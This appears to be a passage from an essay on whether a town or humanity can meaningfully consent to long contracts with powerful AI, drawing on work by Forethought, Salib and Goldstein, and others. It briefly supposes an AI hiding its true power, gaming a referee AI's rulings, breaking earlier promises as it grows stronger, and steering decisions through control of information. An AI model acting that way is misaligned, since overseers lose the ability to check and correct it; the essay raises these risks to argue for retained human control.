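This approach could justify a smaller bargain than the one on offer. The council might accept two years of cheap power, keep its engineers, and let the AI adjust the pumps within limits that the engineers can override. Unlike with the fifty-year bargain, it could then say fairly accurately what it was agreeing to, and most of what it could lose would be money.

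### An AI as referee

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers very large agreements made before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI advances extremely fast. It is mainly about deals between people or countries, but an AI would help to judge or enforce them.

The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of pulling so far ahead that it ends up with 10,000, leaving the other with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is as good to it as a guaranteed 100 units. They could agree to take 5,000 each, which is fifty times as much. But they have to agree before either knows who would win, because the winner would have no reason to share afterwards.

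Two people who wanted to bet on a hard question, such as whether there are objective moral truths, could choose an AI model from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree on the wording of the question, a date, and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. On that date, the model would rule for one of them or cancel the deal. For the agreement between countries, Forethought suggests the two sides might jointly build an AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter cheating. Forethought is unsure whether this would work, though more hopeful than not.

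Forethought also warns that people may agree to deals before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich as a result. A town that sold control of its water for $800 a household might be making the same mistake. Forethought suggests protections such as testing whether people understand a deal, capping what they can stake at perhaps 10 percent of their future resources, and letting a later AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

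The town could also ask for a third AI to act as referee. It would decide whether the network AI had kept the terms, and could end the contract if the council had badly misjudged it. This assumes that the referee is honest, that neither side can influence it, and that it has enough power to make the network AI obey.

The first two assumptions are harder to satisfy in the town than between countries. The United States and China would be about equally unable to work out what the referee was really doing, so both would have reason to insist on careful tests. In the town, the network AI might be able to predict the referee's rulings or find wording that favoured its own side, while the council could do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that two superintelligent AIs could supervise the construction of a third that they both trusted, but each of those two could check the work.

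A shorter contract could reduce the risk, but Forethought points out that if one side has become stronger by the time the parties renegotiate, the new terms will reflect that. A town that signed for two years might get a much worse offer in the third year, when it depended on the AI, while a fifty-year contract would at least fix the price. But a fixed price protects the town only if someone can hold the AI to it. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements.

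### Many small contracts instead of one large one

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They aim to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI, so they don't discuss whether people understand the terms. But their argument suggests that two parties can both gain from a trade even if neither can follow the other's thinking.

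They start with a choice between attacking the other side and leaving it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to sue in.

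A person might make a small trade with an AI, such as some computing time for a new vaccine, in which each side gains 3. The amount at stake is small enough for a court to handle, and the two can trade again the next day. After 1,667 such trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

That result depends on how patient the traders are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would in general only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking an unsuspecting partner. Peace would then require larger gains per trade or more patient traders. A gain of 6 per trade, for example, would make the series worth 6,000.

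In this model, the AI has to respond to incentives and have something to lose that courts can take away, but it doesn't have to be honest. Salib and Goldstein would add legal duties, such as keeping records of how an AI uses its computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the AI towards becoming ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet.

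They accept that none of this would restrain an AI that had no use for people's work and could defeat them while losing almost nothing. They expect trade to remain worthwhile for much less powerful AIs, because even an AI that is better than people at everything may prefer to spend its time on the most valuable tasks and pay people to do the rest. If so, contracts might work for a long time. But anyone relying on them would need to know roughly how powerful the AI was, and the AI would have a reason to hide its power.

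The town could apply the idea by trading the AI a month's cooling water for a month's electricity. Neither side would need to understand the other's plans. The council would only have to check that the power arrived and how much water was left, and if the AI didn't deliver, the town would lose a month's cooling water. The town can judge this trade fairly well and make it without handing over the pumps. That is a good reason to refuse the original offer, which gives the AI control of something the town cannot live without.

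### How surgeons and pilots differ

The strongest objection to this caution is that people already trust their lives to experts whose work they don't understand. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't know what the surgeon is doing, and most passengers couldn't explain how a plane stays up. If their consent is valid, a town might reasonably say that its consent is valid too.

Much of this trust rests on track records. Airlines have flown a vast number of flights, and passengers can see how rarely planes crash without understanding aerodynamics. An AI could build a record too, and it would deserve much more confidence after running a hundred towns' water for twenty years than on its first day. But an AI, unlike a pilot, might become a thousand times more capable in a short time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a sincere promise from a weaker AI may not bind the stronger system it becomes,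 and a good record could become a poor guide for the same reason.

Rival experts also matter. A patient who understands very little can still ask for a second opinion, and if the operation goes wrong, another surgeon, who may have no reason to protect the first, can examine the records. If no person could understand the AI's work, the town would depend on other AIs to check it. That might be good enough if those AIs were independent and could show people the faults they found.

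Surgeons have an incentive to be careful because they can lose their licences and patients can sue them. A pilot has an even stronger one because she is on the plane. The network AI lacks the pilot's incentive because it doesn't drink the water. It could put up money or property as security, as Salib and Goldstein's approach would allow, but this would deter it from cheating only if it valued what it might lose more than what it could gain.

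Explanation also depends on shared concepts. A surgeon may be unable to teach a patient surgery in an afternoon, but she can tell him that the operation might leave his hand numb, and they both know what that means. Rost makes a similar point about a judge's 200-page opinion, which few people will read but whose reasoning a diligent reader could follow. When an expert's options include things that people have no concept of, she cannot give them even a brief explanation of those things.

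The expert's authority is also limited. The political philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls it a fallacy to infer that someone has the right to be in charge from the fact that they know more. When a patient lets a surgeon remove her gallbladder, his authority covers only her treatment and ends when she goes home.

So the objection refutes the claim that people must understand an expert's methods. It also supports using AI for jobs where people can judge the results, replace the provider and recover from a failure. It gives much less support to the fifty-year offer, since passengers can trust a pilot without understanding her partly because of the same kinds of checks that the town would risk losing.

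### Who could say yes for a town, or for everyone

A woman who lets an AI manage the rainwater tank in her garden takes most of the risk herself, and her consent is a good reason to leave her alone. The town's network is different because its residents all use the same pipes. If 60 percent vote for the contract, the other 40 percent get the AI too, even though they have not consented. The vote may still be a fair way to decide, as it is for roads and taxes, but then the contract's legitimacy comes from democratic government and not from everyone's agreement. People downstream who share the river don't get a vote.

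Giving the AI a task can turn into letting it govern, even if the town may seem to be doing no more than a passenger does with a self-driving car. Running the water network includes keeping the pressure steady, but in a drought someone also has to decide whether the farms, the hospital or the AI's own computers get water first, and engineering skill can't settle that. The council could keep such decisions for itself, much as Wisconsin's court let COMPAS inform sentences but not decide them. Rost thinks that division works as long as judges can still form their own view. If the council relied on the AI to say how much water was left and what each choice would lead to, the AI could still have most of the influence over the decision.

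It is even less clear who could consent for humanity. If everyone had to agree, one person could block any project, including one that would save millions of lives, and people not yet born could not agree to anything. Aguirre's demand for a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole makes more sense as a call for fair and accountable government. He says that large majorities of the public, when asked, want slower and more careful AI development. Opinion polls make it hard for companies to treat the public's silence as agreement, although a poll is not a decision.

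Majorities often bind minorities, and the losers accept this partly because they may win the next vote. An agreement that nobody can undo removes that chance, so a narrow majority is a much weaker justification for it. If the town elects a council every four years, a fifty-year contract would bind about twelve later councils. The contract could instead lapse after each election unless the new council renewed it, but the council would have a real choice only if the town still had people who could run the pumps.
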